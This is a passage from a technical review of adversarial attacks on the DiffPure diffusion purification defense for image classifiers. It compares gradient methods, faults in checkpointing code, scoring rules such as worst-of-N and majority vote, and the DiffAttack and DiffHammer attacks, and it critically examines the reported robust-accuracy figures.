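The surrogate may have been a bigger problem than the number of iterations. In their other ImageNet experiments, memory limited Lee and Kim to ten network calls per purification. If the same limit applied here, the surrogate covered DiffPure's t* of 0.15 in steps of at least 0.015. On CIFAR-10, steps of 0.010 and 0.025 had weakened the attack by 3 and 16 points, respectively. One of the other ImageNet experiments supports this explanation. Lee and Kim attacked a simpler diffusion purifier with t* = 0.2, again with 20 iterations and 20 EOT samples, and reduced its accuracy to 19.84%. So 20 iterations can greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet,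 at least when the gradient matches the defense.

Later results also suggest that 38.71% was too high. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attacked DiffPure on ImageNet for up to 100 iterations with checkpointed gradients. Accuracy fell to 29.69% with a WideResNet-50-2 and 32.81% with the vision transformer DeiT-S, even though the defense took a majority vote over eight purifications. Nie and colleagues had reported 44.39% and 43.18% for these two classifiers.

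### Attacks with checkpointed gradients

Chen and colleagues (2023) were among the first to attack DiffPure with checkpointing, in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, which uses a diffusion model itself as a classifier. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) report in *ADBM* that this attack left DiffPure with 53.52% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is higher than either of Lee and Kim's results, although checkpointing should have given a more accurate gradient. Li and colleagues attribute the higher figure to too few iterations or too few EOT samples.

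Li and colleagues' attack combined checkpointing with Lee and Kim's settings of 200 iterations and 20 EOT samples. These settings require running the score network 400,000 times per image, and checkpointing roughly doubles that because it repeats every forward pass. In three attacks on 512 images, DiffPure's accuracy averaged 45.83%. They compare this with Lee and Kim's 51.13%, which is for the larger WideResNet-70-16.

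Both attacks used the same number of iterations and samples, so most of the five-point difference should come from replacing the surrogate gradient with the exact one. Some of it may be chance, since a gap of this size is only about 1.7 standard errors if the two groups drew different sets of 512 images.

Li and colleagues also tested whether more computation would strengthen the attack. Accuracy was 45.64% with 40 EOT samples instead of 20, and 46.16% with 400 iterations instead of 200. Neither differs meaningfully from the 45.83% under the original settings. Nie and colleagues had seen a similar plateau when they raised the number of EOT samples, but a gradient that was wrong on average could have caused it. A correct checkpointed gradient has no such bias, so this plateau is better evidence that PGD had reached its limit, though a different kind of attack might still do better.

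Elsewhere in the same paper, DiffPure's robust accuracy is 42.16%, rounded to 42.2% in the main comparison of defenses. The attack is the same, but this version of DiffPure needs less computation because it denoises in five steps instead of 100. It also uses DDIM, a sampling method that, unlike the original, adds no noise while denoising.

| Denoising method | Steps | Clean images | Under attack |
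| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With added noise | 100 | 90.49% | 45.83% |
| With added noise | 10 | 84.77% | 41.02% |
| With added noise | 5 | 68.75% | 31.25% |
| DDIM | 100 | 93.50% | 41.21% |
| DDIM | 5 | 92.38% | 42.16% |
| DDIM | 1 | 91.80% | 41.41% |

With DDIM, robust accuracy was about the same for one step as for 100, so the difference between 45.83% and 42.16% comes from the denoising method and not from the number of steps. A one-step purifier also has no long chain of network evaluations in which gradients could vanish or explode, so the remaining robust accuracy of roughly 41% doesn't depend on a process too long to differentiate.

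The same attack on the five-step version takes 20,000 network runs per image instead of 400,000. Li and colleagues describe this as comparable to the computation AutoAttack needs. They used the five-step version to revisit the choice of t*, and robust accuracy rose from 42.16% at t* = 0.1 to 49.02% at t* = 0.15, while accuracy on clean images fell from 92.38% to 87.89%. This fits Lee and Kim's finding that DiffPure's original setting adds less noise than is best against a strong attack.

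### Faults in checkpointing code

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the second run of each step matches the first. Kassis and colleagues examined earlier attacks and concluded that all existing implementations had problems. They wrote a replacement called DiffGrad, which records the intermediate images and random numbers during the forward pass and reuses them during the backward pass. They also measured how much each fault distorts the gradient, mostly on a single CIFAR-10 image.

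The most serious fault for DiffPure is a rounding mismatch. The purifier's software library, torchsde, converts time into its own number format before counting down from t* in small steps. If the checkpointing code counts down in ordinary floating-point numbers, its time values differ slightly from torchsde's, so the score network gets a slightly different input when the step runs again. Kassis and colleagues measured the resulting error as the length of the difference between the faulty and correct gradients, divided by the length of the correct gradient. The error exceeded 90% once t* reached 0.03 and was about 100% at DiffPure's setting of 0.1.

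They interpret the relative error of 100% as a gradient almost at right angles to the correct one, but two gradients of equal length at an angle of 60 degrees would give the same error. An attacker could still make progress with the wrong gradient in that case. The effect is also surprisingly large for a rounding error, so measuring it on more than one image would be valuable. Kassis and colleagues say that several earlier attacks "likely" used torchsde, so it is unclear how many published results this fault affected.

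Failing to reproduce the noise matters much less for DiffPure, as Kassis and colleagues acknowledge. The noise in each step is added to the image, so it disappears from the derivative, and the stored images already contain its effects. Failing to reproduce the noise can bias gradients in purifiers that use random numbers in more complicated ways, such as those that steer the denoising towards the original input. A related problem arises when the graphics library uses a different routine for the same calculation on the second run. For DiffPure, this changed the gradient by less than 0.01%.

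Using too few EOT samples makes the gradient noisy even when the code is correct. Kassis and colleagues computed the averaged gradient 20 times for each number of samples and measured how much the results varied. The variation kept shrinking until about 64 samples, whereas most earlier attacks had used 10 to 20. DiffGrad processes samples in parallel and can use up to 128 on CIFAR-10.

Whether estimating each gradient from more samples strengthens an attack depends on how many iterations it runs. Li and colleagues gained nothing from doubling their samples to 40, probably because errors in individual steps partly cancel out over 200 iterations. An attack with fewer iterations has less chance to correct a bad step.

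Kassis and colleagues found another fault in the code of DiffHammer, a 2024 attack by Wang and colleagues. DiffHammer purifies with small steps and stores the resulting images, but computes the gradient as if the purifier had taken steps twice as large. Lee and Kim's surrogate uses large steps both to purify and to compute the gradient, so its gradient is at least correct for the process with fewer steps. DiffHammer's gradient is correct for neither process, and in Kassis and colleagues' test its error was about as large as the gradient itself.

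### How the 48.05% compares

Using DiffGrad and only ten steps of AutoAttack, Kassis and colleagues measured a single-purification accuracy of 48.05% for DiffPure on 256 CIFAR-10 images. For comparison, they cite 62.11% from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which also used checkpointing. They attribute the 14-point difference to their more accurate gradients.

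This may be right, but the two attacks also differ in length and other respects, and the summary of the comparison doesn't name the classifier. Results for the WideResNet-28-10 allow a closer comparison, with the same classifier and scoring rule, and they differ in the same direction. Kassis and colleagues got 30.86%, about 25 points lower than Liu and colleagues, when they adopted the latter's stricter rule, under which an attack succeeds if at least one of 20 purifications leads to an error.

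The 48.05% is less of an advance on Lee and Kim, whose surrogate gradient had already brought DiffPure down to 46.84% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 51.13% with a WideResNet-70-16. The new result is about one point higher than the first figure and three points lower than the second. Because one test used 256 images and the other 512, the standard error of each difference is nearly four points, so either difference could be due to chance.

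Lee and Kim needed 200 iterations of PGD, and their AutoAttack run with the surrogate gradient left accuracy at 63.60%. Kassis and colleagues came within about a percentage point of Lee and Kim's PGD result with ten steps of AutoAttack. Better gradients therefore seem to make AutoAttack far more effective against DiffPure, but they don't push single-purification accuracy much below what a long PGD attack achieves with approximate gradients. Li and colleagues' result of roughly 46% is still the lowest for the original 100-step DiffPure.

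### Why BPDA fails on a diffusion purifier

BPDA takes the least compute of any attack on a purifier because it doesn't need the purifier's gradient. It is also one of the weakest attacks against DiffPure. In Lee and Kim's tests, accuracy was almost 35 points higher under BPDA than under PGD with the surrogate gradient.

The chain rule shows what BPDA leaves out. If c is the classifier's gradient at the purified image and G is the matrix of derivatives of the whole purifier, then

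correct gradient = Gᵀ c
BPDA gradient = c

The BPDA gradient agrees with the true gradient when G is close to the identity matrix, which means that a small change to the input appears unchanged in the output. A diffusion purifier preserves some changes and suppresses others. In the Gaussian example at t* = 0.1, a change keeps about 90% of its size if the data have a variance of 1, but only 8% if the variance is 0.01. Images have high variance in some directions and low variance in others. BPDA treats all directions alike, so it uses much of the permitted change on patterns that the purifier will remove.

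*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, published in July 2026, tests this on ImageNet-type photographs with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The researchers built two attacks against a three-step DDIM purifier, then passed the altered images through other purifiers, all in front of the same ResNet-50. One attack used BPDA, and the other used the gradient through the three-step purifier. Both ran for 40 iterations with five EOT samples, so the difference between their results mainly reflects the difference in gradients.

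| Purifier | Attack success with BPDA | Attack success with the purifier's gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| Mean filter | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 15.8% | 63.6% |

BPDA did fairly well against the simple filters but poorly against DiffPure. Its 15.8% against DiffPure is not much better than the 6.0% that PGD achieved while ignoring purification, and DiffPure caused errors on 4.8% of unaltered images.

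The paper attributes this to the structured changes that diffusion purifiers make to clean images, as shown in its response maps. The maps are only indirect evidence, because BPDA's accuracy depends on whether the purifier's derivatives are close to the identity, not on whether its output is close to its input. If a purifier added the same large pattern to every image, BPDA would still give the exact gradient.

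BPDA was more effective against SSNI, a purifier that chooses the amount of noise separately for each image, than against DiffPure. It succeeded against SSNI 64.0% of the time. This may be because SSNI adds little noise to many images and so is closer to the identity on them, but the paper doesn't test this.

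## Counting an attack as successful when any of several purifications fails

More accurate gradients brought DiffPure's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 down from about 71% to about 50%. The figures below 20% come from evaluators who now also count an attack as successful if even one of many purifications gets a wrong label.

### Why one purification says little about one image

Because DiffPure is random, an attacked image gets a wrong label with some probability q on each run. If q is 0.4, the image counts as robust in 60% of runs and as broken in the other 40%, so an evaluator can't learn much about q from a single run.

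Over a whole test set, most of this noise cancels out. With 256 images that all have q = 0.4, purifying each image once gives a score of 60% on average, and the score typically varies by about three percentage points between runs. This kind of test gives an unbiased estimate of how often a defense that purifies each input once gets the label right, so Kassis and colleagues go too far in calling it "statistically invalid".

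The score doesn't show how the errors are spread over the images. A score of 50% could mean that half the images always fail and the other half never do, or that every image fails half the time. An attacker who can submit each image ten times would succeed on 50% of the images in the first case and on 99.9% in the second.

### Four ways to score a random defense

Suppose an evaluator purifies each of S attacked images N times. Let e_ij be 1 if the classifier mislabels purification i of image j, and 0 if it gets the label right. Let v_j be 1 if the most common label for image j is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The four scores are then

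single-purification accuracy = 1 − (1/S) · Σ_j e_1j

average accuracy = 1 − (1/(N·S)) · Σ_j Σ_i e_ij

worst-of-N accuracy = 1 − (1/S) · Σ_j max_i e_ij

majority-vote accuracy = 1 − (1/S) · Σ_j v_j

Single-purification and average accuracy estimate the same quantity, but the average is less noisy. No image can lower average accuracy by more than 1/S, so a few fragile images can't have much effect on it. This contradicts Kassis and colleagues' argument that average accuracy is unreliable because a few such images could dominate it.

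Worst-of-N and majority-vote accuracy depend on how the errors are spread. An image with error probability q survives N independent purifications with probability (1 − q)^N. Under a majority vote with an odd N, if all the errors fall on the same wrong label, it survives with probability

Σ_k C(N, k) · (1 − q)^k · q^(N−k), with k running from (N+1)/2 to N

If each purification independently fails with probability q = 0.4, the chance that an attacked image counts as robust depends on the evaluation rule. It is 60% with a single purification, 0.6^11 or about 0.4% when all N = 11 purifications must succeed, and about 75% under a majority vote, which needs at least six correct labels out of eleven.

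| Error probability per purification | Survives one purification | Survives worst-of-11 | Survives a majority of 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 90% | 31% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.4% | 75% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.004% | 25% |

Voting helps the defender on images that are misclassified after fewer than half of their purifications and hurts on images that are misclassified more often. When the errors are spread over several wrong labels, the correct label can win with fewer than six votes, so the real figures for voting can be somewhat higher than those in the table.

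A deterministic classifier gives the same label every time it sees the same input, so all four scores are equal. Worst-of-N scoring therefore doesn't lower the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network, but it can greatly lower that of a randomized defense.

### Twenty purifications of the finished image

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, count an attack as successful if at least one of 20 purifications of the finished image fails. Kassis and colleagues cite a score of 56.25% under this rule for DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10, but they got 30.86% when they repeated the test. They got 35.16% for the larger WideResNet-70-16. Both attacks ran for 20 steps with ten EOT samples per step.

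The 56.25% is surprisingly high. In their main tests, Liu and colleagues measured 55.96% accuracy for DiffPure on 1,024 images attacked with 20 steps of PGD and ten EOT samples. They describe DiffPure as drawing its prediction once, so the 55.96% presumably reflects a single purification per image. If two attacks are equally strong, accuracy should be much lower when an attack succeeds if any of 20 purifications fails than when only one purification is tested. The attack behind the 56.25% was therefore probably much weaker than PGD.

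Kassis and colleagues attribute the 25-point difference to better gradients. Gradient errors alone are unlikely to explain it, because Liu and colleagues' PGD attack reduced DiffPure to 48.93% with 200 steps and 20 EOT samples. That is within a point of the 48.05% that Kassis and colleagues measured for single purification with the same classifier.

The same results cast doubt on the 62.11% that Kassis and colleagues cite as Liu and colleagues' single-purification score for DiffPure. Liu and colleagues' main results list 62.11% for a version whose diffusion model they fine-tuned on adversarial perturbations, and 55.96% for ordinary DiffPure under the same attack. If Kassis and colleagues took the wrong row, their improvement over the earlier work shrinks from 14 points to eight, and it almost disappears when measured against the 200-step result.

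### Ten purifications at every step of the attack

Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer* (2024), moved the repeated test inside the attack, purifying the current image ten times at every step. They use the ten results both to score the image and to compute its next change, so the scoring adds almost no computing time. Their algorithm returns the lowest score from any step. They tested 512 CIFAR-10 images on a WideResNet-70-16, with up to 150 steps per image in three runs of 50.

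Under ordinary PGD, DiffPure's average accuracy was 52.73% and its worst-of-10 accuracy was 31.05%. Under Wang and colleagues' own attack, which concentrates on purifications that share a weakness, these fell to 42.54% and 22.66%. For 46.3% of the images, some purifications failed and others didn't, so the results for those images depended on the scoring rule.

They tested a faster DiffPure with 20 denoising steps instead of 100. This may have lowered the scores a little, since Li and colleagues found that a ten-step version was about five points less robust than the full one.

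Wang and colleagues also give a statistical argument for repeating the test. Suppose n out of N purifications fail, and the defender wants to know the chance that the image survives M submissions. The best unbiased estimate is

C(N − M, n) / C(N, n)

An unbiased estimate of an image's chance of surviving M submissions provably exists only if the number of sampled purifications, N, is at least M. If two of 20 purifications fail, for example, the estimated chance of surviving five submissions is 105/190, or about 55%. An estimate from a single purification is always 0% or 100%. If each purification has a 40% chance of failing (q = 0.4), that estimate averages 60%, although the true chance of surviving ten submissions is 0.6%. Classifying 20 purifications per image is enough to estimate the risk for every number of submissions up to 20.

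In the paper's example, a face-recognition login allows five attempts. Testing with one purification per image badly underestimated the risk that an attack would succeed within those five attempts, and with two the estimate varied widely. The estimate became stable and accurate at about five purifications.

The rule is much stricter than "worst-of-10" suggests because it is applied at every step of the attack. An image counts as broken if any of its ten purifications fails at any step, and 150 steps add up to 1,500 purifications. If each purification has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the image has a 99% chance of surviving ten purifications but only a 22% chance of surviving 1,500.

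An attacker limited to ten submissions doesn't get 1,500 chances. The attacker can simulate the defense offline any number of times, but an image that was misclassified once in simulation may well be classified correctly when the real system draws new noise. Average accuracy has a milder version of the same problem, because the lowest of many noisy averages tends to lie below the true value.

Liu and colleagues' rule avoids this because all 20 purifications come after the attack has finished. Kassis and colleagues consider it the weaker test, but it is closer to what an attacker with 20 submissions could achieve.

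### Worst-of-N and majority-vote results in DiffBreak

Kassis and colleagues also scored DiffPure at every step of the attack. They ran AutoAttack with exact gradients for up to 100 steps and stopped as soon as it succeeded. At each step, they purified each image ten times on CIFAR-10 and eight times on ImageNet, testing 256 images from each dataset. They ran the attack under two success rules. The first required a wrong label for at least one purified copy, and the second required a wrong majority vote.

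| Dataset, classifier and gradient | Worst-of-N accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2, exact | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, exact | 21.09% | 32.81% |

The BPDA results depend heavily on the scoring rule. Even with this weak attack, a worst-of-10 score of 32.81% makes the defense look broken, while the majority-vote score of 72.27% looks better than Nie and colleagues' original result.

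Worst-of-N scores also make strong and weak attacks look more alike. The exact gradient lowered accuracy by 33 points more than BPDA under the vote, but by only 16 points more under worst-of-10. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' attack lowered average accuracy by 28 points more than BPDA, but worst-of-10 accuracy by only 14 points more. This makes worst-of-N a poor way to compare attacks, and Kassis and colleagues use the vote for that purpose. Under the vote, they found that Lee and Kim's surrogate gradient left accuracy at 43.75%, about four points higher than the exact gradient did.

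They mistakenly give 36.91% as Wang and colleagues' worst-of-10 result for PGD against DiffPure. That figure is for a different purifier. The DiffPure figure is 31.05%, so the improvement to 17.19% is 14 points instead of 20.

Kassis and colleagues also varied the number of purifications per step for the WideResNet-70-16.

| Purifications per step | Worst-of-N accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy | Majority vote on clean images |
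| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 89.06% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 91.02% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 92.19% |

The attack behind the 35.16% in the first row gets one try at each of up to 100 steps and needs to succeed only once, so the figure is not single-purification accuracy in the usual sense. This is probably part of why it is 13 points lower than the 48.05% the same group measured by purifying only the final image, although that attack was also shorter and targeted a different classifier.

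Worst-of-N accuracy differed by at most one image between 10 and 128 purifications, although Kassis and colleagues conclude that it consistently declines as N grows. The attack failed on about 17% of the images even with 128 purifications at each of up to 100 steps. The probability of misclassifying these images under this attack must be very small, so DiffPure seems to protect a minority of images reliably against it.

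The rise in majority-vote accuracy with N has two possible causes. Kassis and colleagues attribute it to larger samples giving a more reliable majority. But repeated scoring during the attack also lowers accuracy more when the vote is small. If each purification of an image has a 30% chance of failing, the chance that at least six of ten fail is about 5% at any one step. If that error probability stays the same, the chance that this happens at least once in 100 steps is 99%. With 128 purifications, a majority is extremely unlikely to fail by chance. The 39.45% may therefore underestimate the accuracy of a ten-way vote against an attacker who submits each image once.

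Voting recovers part of the accuracy that DiffPure lost, but not enough to restore its lead over adversarial training. The highest of these scores, 47.72%, is well below the 66.10% that Lee and Kim list for an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16.

Voting over ten purifications takes little extra time if the defender runs them in parallel. Kassis and colleagues report 5.29 seconds for one purification of a CIFAR-10 image on an A100 GPU, 6.54 seconds for ten and about 26.5 seconds for 128. On ImageNet the time rises faster, from about seven seconds for one purification to 25 seconds for eight.

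### The same rule applied to unattacked images

Random purification also causes errors on unattacked images, and a worst-of-N rule counts those errors too. Kassis and colleagues always use one purification for the clean accuracy they report beside worst-of-N results because, they say, this matches how the defense works in practice. The drop from 89.06% on clean images to 17.19% under attack therefore reflects both the attack and the stricter rule.

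Wang and colleagues scored clean images both ways. The table shows their results for DiffPure under their own attack. ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet with ten classes that are easy to tell apart.

| Dataset and limit | Clean, average | Clean, worst-of-10 | Attacked, average | Attacked, worst-of-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 90.98% | 76.56% | 42.54% | 22.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 90.98% | 76.56% | 66.62% | 35.16% |
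| CIFAR-100, 4/255 | 53.18% | 26.52% | 27.83% | 4.69% |
| ImageNette, 4/255 | 97.03% | 95.31% | 38.36% | 31.25% |

On CIFAR-10, the stricter rule lowers DiffPure's accuracy by 14 points even without an attack. At the usual limit of 8/255, the attack lowers worst-of-10 accuracy by 54 points and average accuracy by 48. The attack therefore reduces accuracy by about as much under either rule, and much of the difference between the average accuracy of 42.54% and the worst-of-10 accuracy of 22.66% comes from instability that is present without an attack.

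The effect is largest on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, where the stricter rule halves DiffPure's accuracy on clean images. The defense already fails on nearly three quarters of the images before the attack, so the attack is only partly responsible for the final accuracy of 4.69%. On ImageNette the rule barely changes accuracy on clean images, so the low scores there are mostly due to the attack.

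Even these clean scores probably understate the effect of the rule. A clean image goes through no attack steps, so it was presumably purified ten times, while an attacked image could be purified 1,500 times. A fair baseline would purify clean and attacked images the same number of times.

### When attackers can resubmit an image

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, had already described the threat that worst-of-N accuracy is meant to measure. Their attacker needs only one misclassification, so it keeps submitting the same image, unchanged, until one occurs. They call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker needs to see only the label each time.

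Their argument compares a random defense with a version that reuses the same noise every time. If the random defense labels an image correctly with probability p, it labels it correctly N times in a row with probability p^N, which shrinks as N grows unless p is 0 or 1. The fixed version gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker. The fixed noise may always fail on a particular image, but averaged over images and draws, the two versions are equally accurate on a single submission, and only the random one does worse when every repeated submission must be labeled correctly.

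Lucas and colleagues limit this threat to settings where attackers can query easily and with little risk, and where the reward for success is high. Wang and colleagues use a small N because they have logins in mind, where the system blocks a user after a few failures. Kassis and colleagues argue for a much larger N because filters for spam, phishing and child sexual abuse material often keep no record of earlier submissions, so attackers can try as often as they like. A filter could store images and repeat its first answer, but an attacker could then change one pixel slightly and get a new random purification.

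Worst-of-N overstates the risk when a failed attempt gets the attacker caught or locked out, because only the first submission matters. Average accuracy gives the right figure in that case. In Wang and colleagues' test, a single submission of an attacked CIFAR-10 image succeeds about 57% of the time, compared with 77% under their worst-of-10 rule.

The right measure depends as much on the attacker's goal as on the number of attempts. Someone who wants to get one forbidden image onto a website needs only one success, so worst-of-N fits. A spammer who sends an image to a million inboxes cares about the share that gets through, which average accuracy measures. If q is 0.4, that share is 40%, even with a million attempts.

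Majority voting reduces the danger of resubmission but doesn't remove it, because the vote's outcome is still random. Lucas and colleagues showed this for randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. Accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, even with 100 copies per vote. In the earlier example with q = 0.4 and eleven purifications, the attack fails on a single submission 75% of the time, but it fails on all of ten submissions only 6% of the time. With q = 0.1, it fails on all ten more than 99% of the time.

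Wang and colleagues' tests show that random purification can make adversarially trained classifiers less robust to attackers who resubmit an input repeatedly. One such classifier had 60.0% robust accuracy on its own, and resubmission could not lower that figure because the classifier is deterministic. With DiffPure in front of it, average accuracy was between 52% and 54% under four attacks, and worst-of-10 accuracy was between 35% and 36%.

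### Removing the randomness

Lucas and colleagues recommend that defenses avoid randomness where possible, and that anyone who proposes a random defense also test a deterministic version. They argue that, under white-box attacks, randomness adds little real robustness and makes evaluation harder. They accept that it helps against attackers who can only search for an adversarial image by querying the model.

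An experiment by Lucas and colleagues suggests that DiffPure is less robust without its randomness. They attacked it with AutoAttack's version of PGD and measured 88% robust accuracy with random noise and 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and three patterns did as well as full randomness. They conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising, since the fixed version keeps about three quarters of it.

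If these figures were right, the better choice would depend on whether the random version failed on the same images each time. If every image had an 88% chance of surviving each submission, the share surviving every submission would fall below 67% after four. If the same 12% of images always failed, that share would stay at 88%.

But the 88% is almost as high as DiffPure's accuracy on clean images, so the attack on the random version had hardly any effect. Nie and colleagues had already lowered accuracy to 70.64% the year before. An attack too weak to overcome three noise patterns would also give the same score for three patterns as for full randomness, whatever the source of the robustness.

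It is also unclear whether the fixed version was fully deterministic. Lucas and colleagues describe the noise added at the start as DiffPure's only random part, but DiffPure adds fresh noise at every denoising step too. If they fixed only the starting noise, the version that scored 67% was still partly random.

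## Attacks that change what is optimized

The attacks described so far maximize the classifier's loss, averaged over several purifications. Two groups argued that this is a poor objective for attacking a diffusion purifier and changed it. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) adds a term that rewards disrupting the denoising. DiffHammer, by Wang and colleagues, concentrates on purifications that a single perturbation can defeat at once. Kassis and colleagues later ran both with exact gradients and concluded that neither improves on the plain attack. Their data support this well for DiffAttack but less well for DiffHammer.

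### DiffAttack's extra loss

If DiffPure works well, the image x′_t at a given noise level during denoising should resemble the image x_t at the same level during noising. DiffAttack adds a loss that grows as the two move apart:

L_dev = average over t of d(x_t, x′_t)

L = L_cls + λ · L_dev

Here d is a distance between two images, L_cls is the usual classification loss, and λ is the weight of the new term. The attacker maximizes L. Kang and colleagues set λ to 1 and sample noise levels evenly from the whole process, which worked better in their tests than sampling from only one end.

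They added the extra term because of vanishing gradients. The classifier's gradient has to pass back through thousands of layers to reach the input, while the gradient of a loss on an intermediate image passes through fewer. They considered classifying the intermediate images instead, but ordinary classifiers do poorly on noisy images, and training a classifier for each noise level would take too much compute.

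Vanishing gradients may not have been the main obstacle. Each denoising step passes the gradient on unchanged and adds a small correction, so the gradient doesn't fade the way it can in a plain stack of layers. PGD also uses only the sign of each entry, so shrinking the whole gradient makes no difference. Li and colleagues found that a one-step purifier was about as robust as the 100-step version when neither added noise while denoising. The extra loss is also imprecise, because it rewards any disturbance of the image, whether or not it leads to a wrong label. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this loss does not repair the gradient of the classification loss.

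They support the loss with a theorem that bounds how far apart the distributions of x_t and x′_t can be. It uses total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The bound is a sum that includes the score network's error on the attacked image and this term:

√(2 − 2 · exp(−‖δ‖² / (8(1 − α))))

δ is the attacker's perturbation, and α is the same quantity as in the noising formula. Kang and colleagues infer that pushing the two distributions apart forces the score network into larger errors. But at t = 0.1 this term alone exceeds 1 as soon as δ is longer than about 0.76, and at lower noise levels it does so even earlier. A perturbation that uses the full CIFAR-10 limit has a length of about 3.5. For perturbations of that size the bound holds whatever the score network does, so the theorem doesn't establish the link.

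### What lowered the accuracy

DiffAttack also changes how the attacker computes gradients. Its segment-wise method is a form of checkpointing, which Kang and colleagues say they were the first to use against diffusion purifiers. In their tests on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, ordinary backpropagation needed about 39 gigabytes for 20 steps and could not handle 30 steps. The segment-wise method needed less than 4 gigabytes for 1,000 steps. At 20 steps, the two methods took almost the same time.

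The table compares DiffAttack's results with those that Nie and colleagues got from AutoAttack and adjoint gradients.

| Dataset and classifier | AutoAttack, adjoint gradient | DiffAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 70.64% | 46.88% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 71.29% | 45.31% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 40.93% | 28.13% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39% | 31.25% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 43.18% | 32.81% |

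The ResNet-50 result is more than ten points below the 38.71% that Lee and Kim measured with 20 iterations, another sign that their ImageNet attack was too weak. Kang and colleagues varied the amount of noise on ImageNet. Robust accuracy was 12.46% with 50 noising steps, 24.62% with 100, 28.13% with 150 and 26.83% with 200. DiffPure's original setting of 150 steps was the best of the four, whereas on CIFAR-10 more noise than DiffPure uses had worked better against stronger attacks.

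These figures may be less precise than they look. Kang and colleagues say they averaged results over three seeds on 512 images. But all nine of their main DiffAttack results against DiffPure, including those under other limits, are multiples of 1/64. For example, 46.88% is 30/64. A score on 512 images has a one-in-eight chance of being such a multiple, so all nine are very unlikely to be multiples by chance. If the results come from only 64 images, each has a standard error of about six points. The 24-point drop on CIFAR-10 would still be far too large to be due to chance.

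It is harder to tell what caused the drop, because DiffAttack makes three changes at once. Besides the new loss and the new gradient method, it keeps optimizing images after the classifier has mislabelled them. Kang and colleagues do this because a single error doesn't show that a random defense will usually fail on an image. The nearest thing to a test of the loss alone is their comparison of different weights:

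| Weight λ of the extra loss | DiffPure's robust accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 54.69% |
| 1 | 46.88% |
| 10 | 53.12% |

The comparison doesn't include λ = 0, which would have separated the effect of the loss from that of the other changes. On 64 images, the three scores would be only 35, 30 and 34 correct labels, so the apparent optimum at λ = 1 could be noise.

Sources also disagree about which gradient DiffAttack used. Kang and colleagues present the segment-wise method as part of the attack, but Kassis and colleagues report that DiffAttack kept the adjoint method for DiffPure. If so, the extra loss and the continued optimization must have made up for poor gradients. If DiffAttack used exact gradients, they could explain nearly the whole drop, since Kassis and colleagues' plain attack reached 48.05% on the same classifier without the extra loss.

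### The gradient dilemma

DiffHammer starts from a limitation of EOT, which works best when one perturbation can fool most purifications. Wang and colleagues argue that for diffusion purifiers, there is often no such perturbation.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an attacker changes one colour value by r. Half of the purifications fail when r is close to 1, and the other half fail when r is close to −1. If the attacker's losses are −(r − 1)² and −(r + 1)², their average is

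−(r² + 1)

This is highest at r = 0, where the attack fools neither half. An attacker who ignored one half could succeed half the time. Wang and colleagues call this conflict the gradient dilemma.

They suspect that the conflict arises from variety within classes. An attacker who wants a cat labelled as a dog could push the image towards any of several breeds, and the best breed to target may change with each draw of noise. In a toy simulation with classes made of separate clusters, the conflict was worst for points where the nearest cluster depended on the noise. They acknowledge that the causes in real images are still unclear.

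Their theorem is weaker than it sounds. It states that averaging is less effective than attacking one group if the best perturbations for the two groups are far enough apart. But the proof compares the best average loss over both groups with the weighted loss on one group, ignoring how a perturbation aimed at that group affects the other. When both groups are counted, no perturbation can have a higher average loss than the one chosen to maximize it. Averaging can still produce fewer errors than attacking one group, as in the example, but the theorem doesn't compare errors.

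### How DiffHammer selects purifications

At each step, DiffHammer records the loss L_i and the classifier's gradient c_i for each of its ten purified copies. It then looks for one shared change Δ to the purified copies that would fool as many of them as possible, estimating the new losses with a linear approximation. Each purification gets a weight between 0 and 1:

q_i = σ(L_i + Δ · c_i)

The function σ increases with the predicted loss, so purifications that resist the shared change contribute little. This search takes almost no time because it uses only the classifier's gradients.

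The weighted gradients still have to pass back through the purifier. If G_i is the matrix of derivatives of purification i, the two attacks compute

plain EOT: (1/N) Σ_i G_iᵀ c_i
DiffHammer: Ĝᵀ · (1/N) Σ_i q_i c_i

Ĝ comes from a single purification, which DiffHammer picks because a step against it should also work against many of the others. Wang and colleagues call this shortcut gradient grafting. It needs one backward pass through the purifier instead of ten, although both attacks still run ten forward passes. DiffHammer then blends the result with the gradients from earlier steps.

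### Gains over plain PGD

In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's accuracy more than any other attack. Two of the other attacks, DMI and TMI, come from research on perturbations that transfer between models. DMI randomly transforms the input, and TMI smooths the gradient.

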